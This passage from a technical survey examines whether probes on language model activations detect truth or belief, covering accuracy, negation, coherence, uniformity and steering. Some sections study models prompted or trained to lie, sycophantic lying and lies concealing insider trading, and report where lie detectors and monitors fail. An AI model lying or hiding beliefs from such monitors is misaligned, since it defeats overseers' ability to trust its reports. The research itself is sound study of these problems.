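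Whether a decoder counts as uniform also depends on the tools available. If a theory could predict which layer holds the truth value of each kind of sentence, a decoder that looked in different layers for different sentences could still be uniform. Failing the uniformity criterion is therefore weaker evidence against belief than failing the use criterion, because it may mean only that nobody has yet found the right way to decode the model.

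### Where to demand accuracy

Accuracy has both kinds of support. If a model has beliefs, true ones should help explain why it performs so well. If its supposed beliefs were mostly false and this made no difference to its performance, we would have little reason to call them beliefs.

The test depends on the kind of belief. If the model either believes or disbelieves each claim, many of its beliefs on the test questions should be true. If it has degrees of belief, those degrees should do well on a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. Herrmann and Levinstein don't set a threshold for passing.

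The accuracy criterion applies only to questions whose answers the model should know, given its training, and the researchers also know. This follows the principle of charity, which Davidson and David Lewis applied to interpreting people. Someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language has to assume that most of the speaker's beliefs are true, because otherwise they cannot work out what the words mean. The assumption applies to obvious matters, such as whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room, but the speaker may be wrong about harder subjects such as monetary policy.

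Yetman's example of a map also supports limiting the requirement. A map of Toronto that gets the highways right and everything else wrong still works well for a driver who stays on the highways. So success in a task is evidence of accuracy only about the things that matter to the task.

One might instead require a model's beliefs to be reasonable given its evidence. Researchers could train a model on lies, and it would be strange to deny that it had beliefs just because it believed those lies. Lewis's own version of charity was closer to this, since he thought an interpreter should attribute to people the errors that anyone with their evidence and training would make.

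Herrmann and Levinstein think this position is tenable but reject it for practical reasons. Nobody knows which falsehoods it would be reasonable to believe after reading most of the good text on the internet, so the standard would be very hard to test. Reasonable beliefs also don't explain success unless they are true. They make an exception for models trained on specially selected or artificial data, where reasonableness might be the better standard. That exception matters for experiments that teach a model something false, because an accuracy test would count against a probe that correctly read the false belief.

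### Training a probe to detect truth

Azaria and Mitchell trained probes only for accuracy. They collected 6,084 true and false statements about cities, companies, animals, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. For the first five topics, they made true statements from tables and false ones by substituting a value from another row, so "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" became "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". For scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and their opposites, and dropped 48 that at least one of two annotators questioned.

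The probe was a network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't succeed by learning about one subject. They tried five layers in each of two models, both of which have 32. These are the accuracies at the best layer, in percent:

| Topic tested | OPT-6.7b, layer 20 | Llama 2 7B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
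| Cities | 81 | 92 |
| Inventions | 73 | 89 |
| Elements | 62 | 69 |
| Animals | 61 | 78 |
| Companies | 81 | 87 |
| Scientific facts | 68 | 83 |
| Average | 71 | 83 |

A probe of the same design on BERT's activations averaged 54% accuracy. OPT-6.7b itself also scored about 54% when asked directly, with a few labelled examples in the prompt. The probe on OPT-6.7b therefore detected something that the model's answers didn't show.

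The lower scores are hard to interpret. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the models' training data contained much more about cities and companies than about elements and animals. If so, the probe may have correctly detected that OPT-6.7b had not learned an element's atomic number. Low accuracy is evidence against a probe only if the model has learned the answers, and asking the model, the most obvious way to check, had barely worked.

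Azaria and Mitchell also tested probes on 245 statements that OPT-6.7b had written itself, of which 48.6% were true. The probes were at most 64% accurate and classified about 70% of the statements as true. When Azaria and Mitchell used some of the statements to choose a higher cut-off, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. They suggest that the probes may have been classifying any plausible sentence as true.

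### Adding the word "not"

None of this tested whether the probes could handle negation. One of Azaria and Mitchell's additional examples was "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress", and the probe correctly gave it a low score. But a probe that treated every sentence containing "not" as false would have done the same.

Levinstein and Herrmann tested negation properly. They rebuilt the probes for the 60-layer LLaMA 30b, using activations from layers 52, 56 and 60. They also added a dataset of 10,000 statements about capitals, and kept the most accurate of ten probes for each layer and dataset. Their results on ordinary sentences were similar to Azaria and Mitchell's.

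They then negated statements from two of the datasets, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true. They trained the probes in two ways:

- Without negations: the training data contained only ordinary statements, and left out the topic of the test.
- With negations: the training data contained all the ordinary statements, including those whose negations were in the test, and also negated statements from the other topic.

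These are the accuracies, in percent:

| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts, ordinary | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Scientific facts, negated, trained without negations | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Scientific facts, negated, trained with negations | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies, ordinary | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Companies, negated, trained without negations | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
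| Companies, negated, trained with negations | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

When scientific facts were negated, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to roughly 40–60%. Five of the six scores for probes trained without negations were below the 50% expected from guessing. Training with negations helped, but the probes were still far less accurate than on ordinary statements, even though their training data included the original version of every test statement.

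Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the original probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in ordinary statements. LLaMA might still have had a representation of truth that the probes missed. *Truth is Universal*, which starts from the probes' failure, later reported a classifier that told simple true and false statements apart with 94% accuracy.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tried to separate the two possibilities. They altered Azaria and Mitchell's statements by adding typos, negating them, changing the word order or translating them into French and Spanish. They then trained new probes on the altered statements instead of reusing the old ones. On the original statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. AUROC fell as the altered wording became less probable under the model, for both linear and nonlinear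 probes. Haller and colleagues conclude that the scores fell because the model's representations depend on familiar wording.

However, the model's own true-or-false answers got worse even faster than the probes did. Some of the altered sentences may have been harder for the model to understand. If so, it no longer met the condition of knowing the answer.

### Properties that coincide with truth

Researchers can add negations to a dataset easily enough, but other properties are much harder to separate from truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list several that would have given a probe an impressive score on the original statements:

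- true and written in the style of Wikipedia
- true and easily verified online
- true and commonly believed
- true, or asserted in textbooks
- accepted by the scientific community

Some properties that usually coincide with truth are easier to rule out than others. Researchers can use common misconceptions to separate truth from popular opinion, because experts know the right answer and most people don't. But the two conditions on accuracy tests make some other properties almost impossible to separate from truth. The model should know the answer, so the fact has to be something it could have learned from its training text, much of which is online. The researchers must know the answer too, so for scientific claims they rely on what scientists accept. To separate "true" from "accepted by scientists", they would need a claim that scientists accept but that they know is false, and convincing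 evidence against such a claim would soon change what scientists accept.

This is why Herrmann and Levinstein exclude claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" and "humans have free will" from accuracy tests, although they want to know what models think about them. For the same reason, we can't infer from a perfect score how a probe would classify such claims. A probe for truth and a probe for scientific consensus would classify every usable test statement the same way, but could differ on an open question.

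Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. Azaria and Mitchell's dataset includes the statement that humans have five senses, which is widely taught but not clearly true. If the labels match common opinion in such cases, a probe for common opinion will score higher than a probe for truth.

One partial remedy is to use facts that exist only in the prompt. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest describing an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, and probing the statement that a ball drawn at random is purple. They propose this to test degrees of belief, since the correct probability is 40%. It would also help with coincidences, because no website describes this urn and no scientist has a view about it. But a model might represent what is true in a described situation differently from what is true in the world, so success with urns wouldn't guarantee that the probe works on ordinary facts.

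The measured accuracy of a lie detector can depend heavily on the choice of test cases. *Did You Lie* compares models prompted to lie with 13 models trained to lie, whose hidden beliefs were checked in their written reasoning. On prompted lies, detectors based on activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, the detectors' performance on prompted lies improved with model capability across 31 models of up to a trillion parameters. On the trained liars, the median fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. A prompt that asks for a lie leaves its own traces in the activations, and the detectors may have relied partly on those traces.

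## Whether a model has one coherent representation of truth

A probe's accuracy on test statements can't show whether the probe tracks truth or one of the many properties that coincide with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for what a probe reads from a model also include coherence and uniformity.

### What the two standards require

If a model has degrees of belief, coherence as Herrmann and Levinstein define it means that they should obey the laws of probability. For any claims A and B,

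P(not A) = 1 − P(A)

P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B).

Suppose a probe assigns a probability of 90% to "Paris is in France" and 80% to "Proust was a French author". It should then assign 10% to "Paris is not in France" and between 70% and 80% to the two claims joined by "and". Assigning 85% to the joined claim would be incoherent, because two claims can't be more likely to both be true than either is alone.

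Coherence also requires a probe to give the same score to different phrasings of the same claim. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" describe the same arrangement, even though logic alone doesn't make them equivalent.

Researchers can test coherence without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.

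Uniformity requires that truth be decoded the same way for every subject. At one extreme, a single direction at a single layer would give the truth value of any sentence. At the other, the direction would change from sentence to sentence even within a narrow subject. Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to fall in between. They count a reversed direction as a different decoding. If a high score means "true" for cities and "false" for numbers, interpreting the score requires knowing the subject.

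Neither standard requires perfect coherence, since people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' degrees of belief were rarely exactly coherent, but that modest adjustments were usually enough to make them so. Smolin and Wilder discuss a model that gives an event a 60% chance but turns down a bet on it at 2:1 odds, which would gain 0.8 times the stake on average (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1). Such conflicts were much less common in the most capable models. That result concerns the models' answers, though, and a probe could still give incoherent readings from the activations of a model that answers coherently.

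### Searching for truth without labels

Because coherence needs no labels, it can also be used to train a probe. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS):

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻).
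2. Record an activation for each text, and subtract the average "Yes" activation from the first and the average "No" activation from the second. This stops the probe from simply telling "Yes" from "No".
3. Train a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability p that the text is true. Training minimises the average over all pairs of [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².
4. Answer "yes" to a question if the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is above 0.5.

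The first term of the loss penalises inconsistency, because the two probabilities should add up to 1. On its own, it would allow a probe to answer 0.5 every time. The second term prevents this by penalising a lack of confidence:

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
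| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so the method doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result, so their reported accuracy can't fall below 50%. The loss also pushes a coherent 60% towards 99%, so the probe's outputs can't be read as the model's degrees of belief.

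CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models on ten datasets. Asking the same models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This result would be expected if CCS read what the model represented as true and not what it was about to write. But the wrong answers didn't mislead most of the models, so the evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

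Levinstein and Herrmann later tried CCS on LLaMA 30b, using simple statements and their negations. Their linear probes reached a very low loss, between 0.002 and 0.004, so the probes' outputs were almost perfectly consistent across negation. But the probes were only 53% to 56% accurate, so what they had found had almost nothing to do with truth.

### Why any yes-or-no feature passes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this can happen with any feature at all. Let h be 1 or 0 for each question according to any rule, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Now take a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Its loss is

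[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = [h − h]² + 0 = 0.

The second term is zero because either h or 1 − h is always 0. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters, so this probe would output "yes" with complete confidence and perfect consistency, whether or not cats were mammals.

A second theorem shows that any trained probe can be changed to follow any rule for answering the questions and still score exactly as well under a slightly corrected, symmetrical version of the loss. The change is to replace each of the probe's two probabilities p with 1 − p wherever the probe and the rule disagree.

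As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the theorems show only that such probes exist. A linear probe can't implement the letter-counting rule unless the activations encode it linearly, and even then training might favour a probe that tracks truth. They therefore tested what CCS finds in practice, mostly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

In one experiment, the researchers gave the model film reviews, each followed by a claim that the review was positive or negative. They added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the training runs produced a probe that distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

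This result is a little surprising given CCS's consistency term. Both texts in a pair contain the same added word, so a probe that detected only "Banana" would give them the same probability and have a high loss. The probe must have detected a combination, such as whether "Banana" appeared with "positive" or with "negative". Models evidently encode some such combinations, so CCS can find more features than one might expect.

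In a more realistic version, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the text, rather than Alice's view itself.

In another experiment, Alice never stated an opinion on the text being classified, but earlier examples showed that she always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answers Alice would have given about companies, but did well on other topics. These probes differed from the successful ones only in their random starting weights.

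The consistency term may contribute little to CCS's results. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the data vary most and ignores consistency, gave answers similar to those from CCS when applied to the differences within pairs. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly points out that subtracting the averages in step 2 removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, but the next most prominent need not be knowledge.

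One could add more logical constraints. A rule about conjunctions would exclude letter counting, because the number of letters in "A and B" has nothing to do with whether A and B are each true. It wouldn't exclude a feature that tracks Alice's beliefs, which could be as coherent as the model's own. Burns suggested that a model would contain only a few such truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because tracking what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text.

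A system with no views can also be highly coherent. *JevBench* (2026), which tests the coherence of models' output probabilities, includes a reference model that ignores its input and gives every possible answer the same probability. This model scores 89.4 out of 100 for coherence, although its accuracy is at chance. Among real models, the more accurate ones tended to be more coherent. Incoherence is therefore much stronger evidence against a candidate for belief than coherence is in its favour.

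### Why probes fail on negated sentences

The probes that Levinstein and Herrmann trained with labels failed a basic test of coherence, since they often gave the wrong answer once a sentence contained "not". In *Truth is Universal*, Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed that models encode the truth of a statement along two directions:

activation = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P.

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, p is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one, and μ is the average activation for that topic and type of sentence. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. Along t_P, the polarity direction, true and false swap places when the sentence is negated:

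| Statement | τ | p | Multiple of t_G | Multiple of t_P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Both directions separate true from false affirmative sentences, so a probe trained only on those sentences will usually mix the two. Its accuracy on negated sentences then depends on which direction is stronger. Suppose the directions are perpendicular and have lengths g and k, and the probe uses the difference between the average true and the average false affirmative statement. Measured from the average for its sentence type, a true affirmative statement has a score proportional to g² + k², and a true negated statement has a score proportional to g² − k². If g is 2 and k is 1, these scores are 5 and 3, and the probe classifies negated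 statements well. If the lengths are equal, the negated score is 0, and the probe does no better than chance on negated statements. If g is 1 and k is 2, the negated score is −3, and the probe tends to label true negated statements false and false ones true.

Training on both kinds of sentence fixes this by isolating t_G. According to Bürger's summary of *Truth is Universal*, the same structure appeared in Gemma 7B, LLaMA 2 13B and LLaMA 3 8B, and a classifier built on it detected more complex, realistic lies with 95% accuracy. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted t_G on the newer Qwen3-32B, using statements about cities, Spanish–English translations and the negations of both. There, t_G separated true from false perfectly within the affirmative sentences and within the negated ones. On 200 other statements, its AUROC was between 0.94 and 1.00 in each of the study's 15 models, but at a threshold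 that misclassified 1% of false statements as true, it typically classified only half of the true ones correctly.

A probe can be coherent under negation for simple facts. The direction t_P alone is not, because interpreting it requires already knowing whether the sentence is negated.

### From layer to layer

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." The probes from layer 4 onwards were nearly perfect on new sentences of the same type. But on negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false sentences above true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds.

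The balance between the two directions explains the change. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations and t_G for about 10%. A probe gets negation backwards when t_P dominates in this way. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, t_G accounted for more than t_P, whose share was falling.

Layer 12 is the layer that Bürger and colleagues studied in this family of models. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing and doesn't hold for truth in language models universally. This favors coherence, because the model goes on to compute something for which a single direction is enough. It also means that a probe's failure at an early layer is weak evidence about the model as a whole.

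They then made the statements harder to check:

| Type | Examples, from easiest to hardest |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | One fact; one negated fact; two facts joined by "and" |
| Counting | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille."; the same with five cities; six cities and two countries |
| Arithmetic | 37 + 15 = 52; (37 + 15) − 4 = 48; (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

Probes transferred well among the retrieval tasks and to lists of two cities, which a model can check as two separate facts, but badly to longer lists. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. In arithmetic, a probe trained on two operations stayed below 0.65 on three.

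Some probes transferred well between subjects. At layer 25, a probe trained only on sums with one operation had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three kinds of geographical fact. When the prompt asked whether the statement was correct, a probe trained on two operations did equally well. Asking this question also changed the probes' directions. For the retrieval tasks, the directions found with the question were almost perpendicular to those found without it, though different wordings of the question led to similar directions.

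The probes may have failed on harder statements because the models didn't know whether the statements were true. Poulis and colleagues labelled each statement as true or false but didn't check whether the models could tell. If a model can't work out (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) by the end of the sentence, it has no belief for the probe to read. With one of the prompts, even a probe trained on three-operation sums had an AUROC of only 0.59 on new ones. The lists of five cities are stronger evidence against a uniform representation, because the score of 0.82 shows that the activations carried information about the answer, and the probe for two cities missed most of it. However, the harder statements were also longer, which may have affected the probes too.

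### Separate directions or a shared one

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue that a model has many truth directions that can't be reconciled. They had models answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, and trained a linear probe on each dataset to predict whether the model's answer was right. The main results are for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct.

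Probes transferred between similar datasets, such as two sets of general knowledge questions, but mostly did badly on others. The cosine similarity between most pairs of probes was below 0.5, and pairs with more similar directions transferred better (a correlation of 0.59). When Azizian and colleagues forced the probes to use as few components of the activation as possible, most pairs shared less than 15% of their components.

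Training on six datasets and testing on the seventh didn't solve the problem. Neither did searching for the best weighted sum of the other six probes, even when labels from the seventh dataset guided the search. With a cautious threshold suited to unfamiliar tasks, the probes misclassified only 9% of incorrect answers as correct on average, but they also identified only 24% of the correct ones.

*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found a similar pattern in five models. It compared directions for correctness on a science test, a biology test and a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. No pair had a cosine similarity above 0.31, and most similarities were within 0.17 of zero.

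Some of these cosine similarities are rather high for directions described as "orthogonal." Qwen's activations have 3,584 components, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.02. A similarity of 0.3 is therefore far above chance, although the two directions are still far from identical.

A bigger problem is that Azizian and colleagues trained their probes to detect a model's errors, not to read its beliefs. Suppose a model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and gives that answer. A representation of what the model believes should mark the answer as true, but the probe's label for it is "incorrect". To predict its own errors, a model would need some sign of uncertainty or difficulty, and there is no reason to expect that sign to look the same in arithmetic and in biology. The study is therefore good evidence that error detectors don't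 transfer, but much weaker evidence that models lack a uniform representation of truth.

By contrast, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) conclude in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* that a model may contain a single boundary between truthful and untruthful. According to Poulis and colleagues, probes trained on one task in that study failed on others, but probes trained on more than 40 varied datasets transferred better. They also describe a 2025 study by Bao and colleagues, in which truth directions transferred well to simple logical transformations of a statement but less well to broad sets of exam and trivia questions. They suspect that the exam questions were harder to check, but such questions also cover more subjects and can be ambiguous, which could also explain the weaker transfer.

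### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model has truth directions at every level of generality, from some that work in every domain to some that work in only one. A probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of these directions, so its failure in other domains doesn't show that the model has no general one.

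They collected true and false statements of five types:

| Type | Example of a true statement |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | A judgement that an action is, or isn't, wrong |

They added two datasets about lying. For sycophantic lying, they first asked the model a multiple-choice science question. Then they asked it again, adding a message from a user who claimed to be an expert and favoured a particular answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched from its original answer to the user's. The honest cases used the same question and user, but the user favoured the model's original answer.

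For the other type, "expectation-inverted" lying, Ying and colleagues prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user would then expect falsehoods, so the researchers counted true statements as lies.

They trained linear probes at layer 33 of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from its own domain. Probes trained on any of the five types of truth also worked well on the other four, and on most of a set of earlier tests in which a model lies to achieve a goal, such as concealing insider trading. But their AUROC was only about 0.55 on both new kinds of lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types of truth, so it tended to rank true and false examples in the wrong order.

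A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each one, about as well as the best probe for that domain. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that general truth directions exist.

The failure on sycophantic lying may have occurred because the model came to represent the user's answer as true, and so wasn't lying. If a professor of physics at Stanford says that the answer to a physics question is A, that is evidence for A. A model that switches to A may now represent A as true, in which case a truth probe that read "true" would be correct. The model's behaviour partly fits this explanation, because it switched less often when it had been confident and when its original answer was correct. Ying and colleagues got the same results when they kept only cases in which the original answer was correct, but a user can persuade a model to abandon a correct answer too. The study shows more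 clearly that the activations carry information about whether an answer matches the one the model would have given without the user's opinion, since a probe trained on these cases could distinguish answers that matched from answers that didn't.

Later training seems to affect how well probes for ordinary truth detect sycophantic lying. In both the 70-billion and the 8-billion-parameter Llama models trained only to predict text, these probes had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying. In the corresponding chat models, the AUROC was 0.62 and 0.59, respectively. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The shift is less certain in two Qwen models, where it appeared only when the researchers constrained the probes' weights more strongly.

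### Measuring whether two probes agree

Ordinary cosine similarity treats every direction in activation space as equally important. But the activations in this study varied along fewer than 100 of their 8,192 dimensions to any meaningful extent, and a probe's weights along the remaining ones hardly affect its scores. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the similarity of two probes, w_A and w_B, by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

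similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B)).

Suppose activations have two independent components, with variances of 1 and 0.01, and the probes' weights are (1, 3) and (1, −3). The ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which makes the probes look nearly opposite. The weighted similarity is (1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09) = 0.83, because the probes' weights match on the only component that varies much.

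The weighted measure predicted how well a probe trained on one domain would do on another with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect linear fit, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. Low cosine similarities, such as those in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, are therefore poor evidence that two probes detect different things.

The 0.98 is less remarkable than it looks, because the formula is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements and each domain's own probe was almost perfect. Any other probe whose scores closely follow that probe's must also do well. The measure shows precisely how far two probes agree, but not why. It also gives no reason to discount the low scores that Azizian and colleagues' probes got on other tasks, since those were measured directly and don't depend on any measure of similarity.

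### Erasing some directions and steering along others

Ying and colleagues used null-space projection in two stages to find both domain-general and domain-specific directions. They first trained probes on all domains together. The first general direction they found was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the domain, and the next few were also accurate in every domain. They then removed the general directions, along with others shared by several domains, and trained new probes on single domains. Most of these were still accurate in their own domain but close to chance in the others.

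They also used LEACE to erase one type of truth at a time. Probes retrained on the other types performed as well as before on their own type, at chance on the erased type, and in between on the rest, depending on the pair. In a statistical model fitted to these results, most of the shared information came from directions common to three to six types. This is good evidence against the two simplest views, that a language model has a single truth direction or that it has a separate one for each type.

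But a probe can find a direction that the model never uses, so Ying and colleagues also tested steering, on Llama 3.1 8B. They used 1,024 factual questions, each with its correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They added a fixed multiple of a direction at layer 15, and measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer).

The change averaged +0.05 across 14 domain-specific directions and was −0.07 for the general direction. On the questions where the model had most strongly favoured the correct answer, the changes were about +0.10 and −0.11, respectively. The helpful directions worked mostly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but it raised the wrong answer's probability more.

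These effects are small. Assuming natural logarithms, a correct answer that was originally 3 times as likely as the wrong one becomes 3.15 times as likely after a change of +0.05 and 2.80 times as likely after a change of −0.07. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that steering changed the model's confidence but did not reliably change its answers. They don't report a control with random directions of the same length.

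They offer two explanations for the difference. The first is that the test contained only factual questions. Many of the domain-specific directions came from factual datasets, whereas the general direction also had to fit sycophantic lying. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one, which supports this explanation. If it is right, a different set of questions might have favoured the general direction.

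The other explanation is that the general direction is a combination of domain-specific directions, and only the domain-specific ones affect the output. The general direction would then be useful for monitoring a model but not for controlling it. The steering test can't support this explanation over the first, because it used only one general direction and one kind of question. A fairer test would use questions from several domains and steer along a direction shared by all the factual domains but not fitted to sycophancy.

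### Does a direction that fits every domain count as uniform?

Even if steering had worked, a probe that succeeds in every domain it was trained on may not have found anything that the domains share. Suppose a model stores the truth of statements about cities in the first component of its activations, about numbers in the second and about animals in the third, and that the other two components are 0 in each case. The score

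h₁ + h₂ + h₃

is then right about all three subjects, although the model represents truth in three unrelated ways. If it stores the truth of statements about plants in a fourth component, the same score is 0 for every statement about plants.

Azizian and colleagues found that training one probe on all seven datasets worked about as well as adding up the seven separate probes, and only slightly worse than using the right probe for each. They took this as evidence that the directions are separate. Ying and colleagues took the success of their joint probe as evidence that a general direction exists. Both results are compatible with the example above, so we can't use joint training to tell which interpretation is right.

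Uniformity matters because it would let a probe decode beliefs about new subjects, so the probe should be tested on a domain left out of its training. A probe trained on any one of the five types of truth worked on the other four, and three unrelated components could not produce this much uniformity. The joint probe hasn't been tested this way on sycophantic or expectation-inverted lying, because its training included both.

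It also faces a more basic difficulty with expectation-inverted lying. To do well both there and on ordinary facts, a probe has to classify "Paris is in France" as honest in one prompt and as a lie in the other, so the direction it finds can't represent literal truth. It may track something like whether a statement is what the situation calls for. That could be valuable to an auditor, but a model's belief about Paris shouldn't change when someone asks it to play a liar.

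A decoder that used different directions for different subjects could still be uniform if it also worked on new subjects. Azizian and colleagues tried a similar approach, training 16 small networks together with a mechanism that chose among them based on the activation. This decoder did no better than a single linear probe on a task left out of training.

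## Whether truth representations are used as beliefs are

A probe could detect truth accurately, coherently and in every subject without detecting a belief, if the representation it finds has no effect on what the model writes. Herrmann and Levinstein's use standard is meant to exclude such cases. Use is harder to test for belief than for grammar, because the effect of changing a belief also depends on the model's aims.

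### The umbrella and the newspaper

Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate the use standard with prompts that state the aim. In one, it is raining, and someone who wants to stay dry can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. The researcher then pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper because it offers some protection, that is evidence that the model was using that activation as a belief. In another prompt, a buyer who wants to save money chooses between record players at $50 and $75. Pushing "75 is bigger than 50" towards "false" should make the model recommend the $75 one as cheaper.

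To see why the aim matters, suppose the choice is only between the umbrella and the newspaper. The model gives the umbrella a probability p of keeping the person dry, and the newspaper a probability of 0.4. An edit lowers p from 0.95 to 0.05:

| Aim | Advantage of the umbrella | Choice before the edit | Choice after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the person dry | p − 0.4 | Umbrella | Newspaper |
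| Get the person wet | 0.4 − p | Newspaper | Umbrella |
| Give the person something to read | Always negative | Newspaper | Newspaper |

The same change of belief has opposite effects under the first two aims and no effect under the third. So if an edit has no effect, the model may still hold the belief but have an aim that makes the belief irrelevant.

A stricter test based on the table is to make the same edit under opposite aims. A change of belief should push the answer in opposite directions, whereas an edit that only made the model less likely to write "umbrella" would push it the same way both times.

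The prompt about the rain never contains the sentence "umbrellas help keep people dry", so there is no activation for that sentence to edit. A researcher could add the sentence to the prompt, but would then be editing how the model processes a statement it was just given. Otherwise, the researcher has to find where the model retrieves the fact as it processes the text about umbrellas, and a probe trained on whole sentences doesn't show where that happens.

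### Making a model call a false statement true

Researchers have mostly run a simpler test, in which the model classifies a statement as true or false. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used this test on Llama 2 models.

They first looked for activations that might hold a statement's truth value. They gave the model some labelled examples, then "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and a request for a label. They then replaced its activations one at a time with those from a run in which the city was Toronto. Replacements at three places affected the label: the city's name, the end of the statement, and the last position in the prompt, where the model was preparing to output "true" or "false". The end of the statement was the best candidate, since the model had processed the whole claim by then but was not yet preparing its answer.

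Marks and Tegmark then trained probes on statements about cities and tested the resulting directions on statements about Spanish, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'". They added the direction at the end of false statements and subtracted it at the end of true ones. Let D be the model's average probability for "TRUE" minus its average probability for "FALSE". For false statements, the effect of the edit is

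(D after the edit − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

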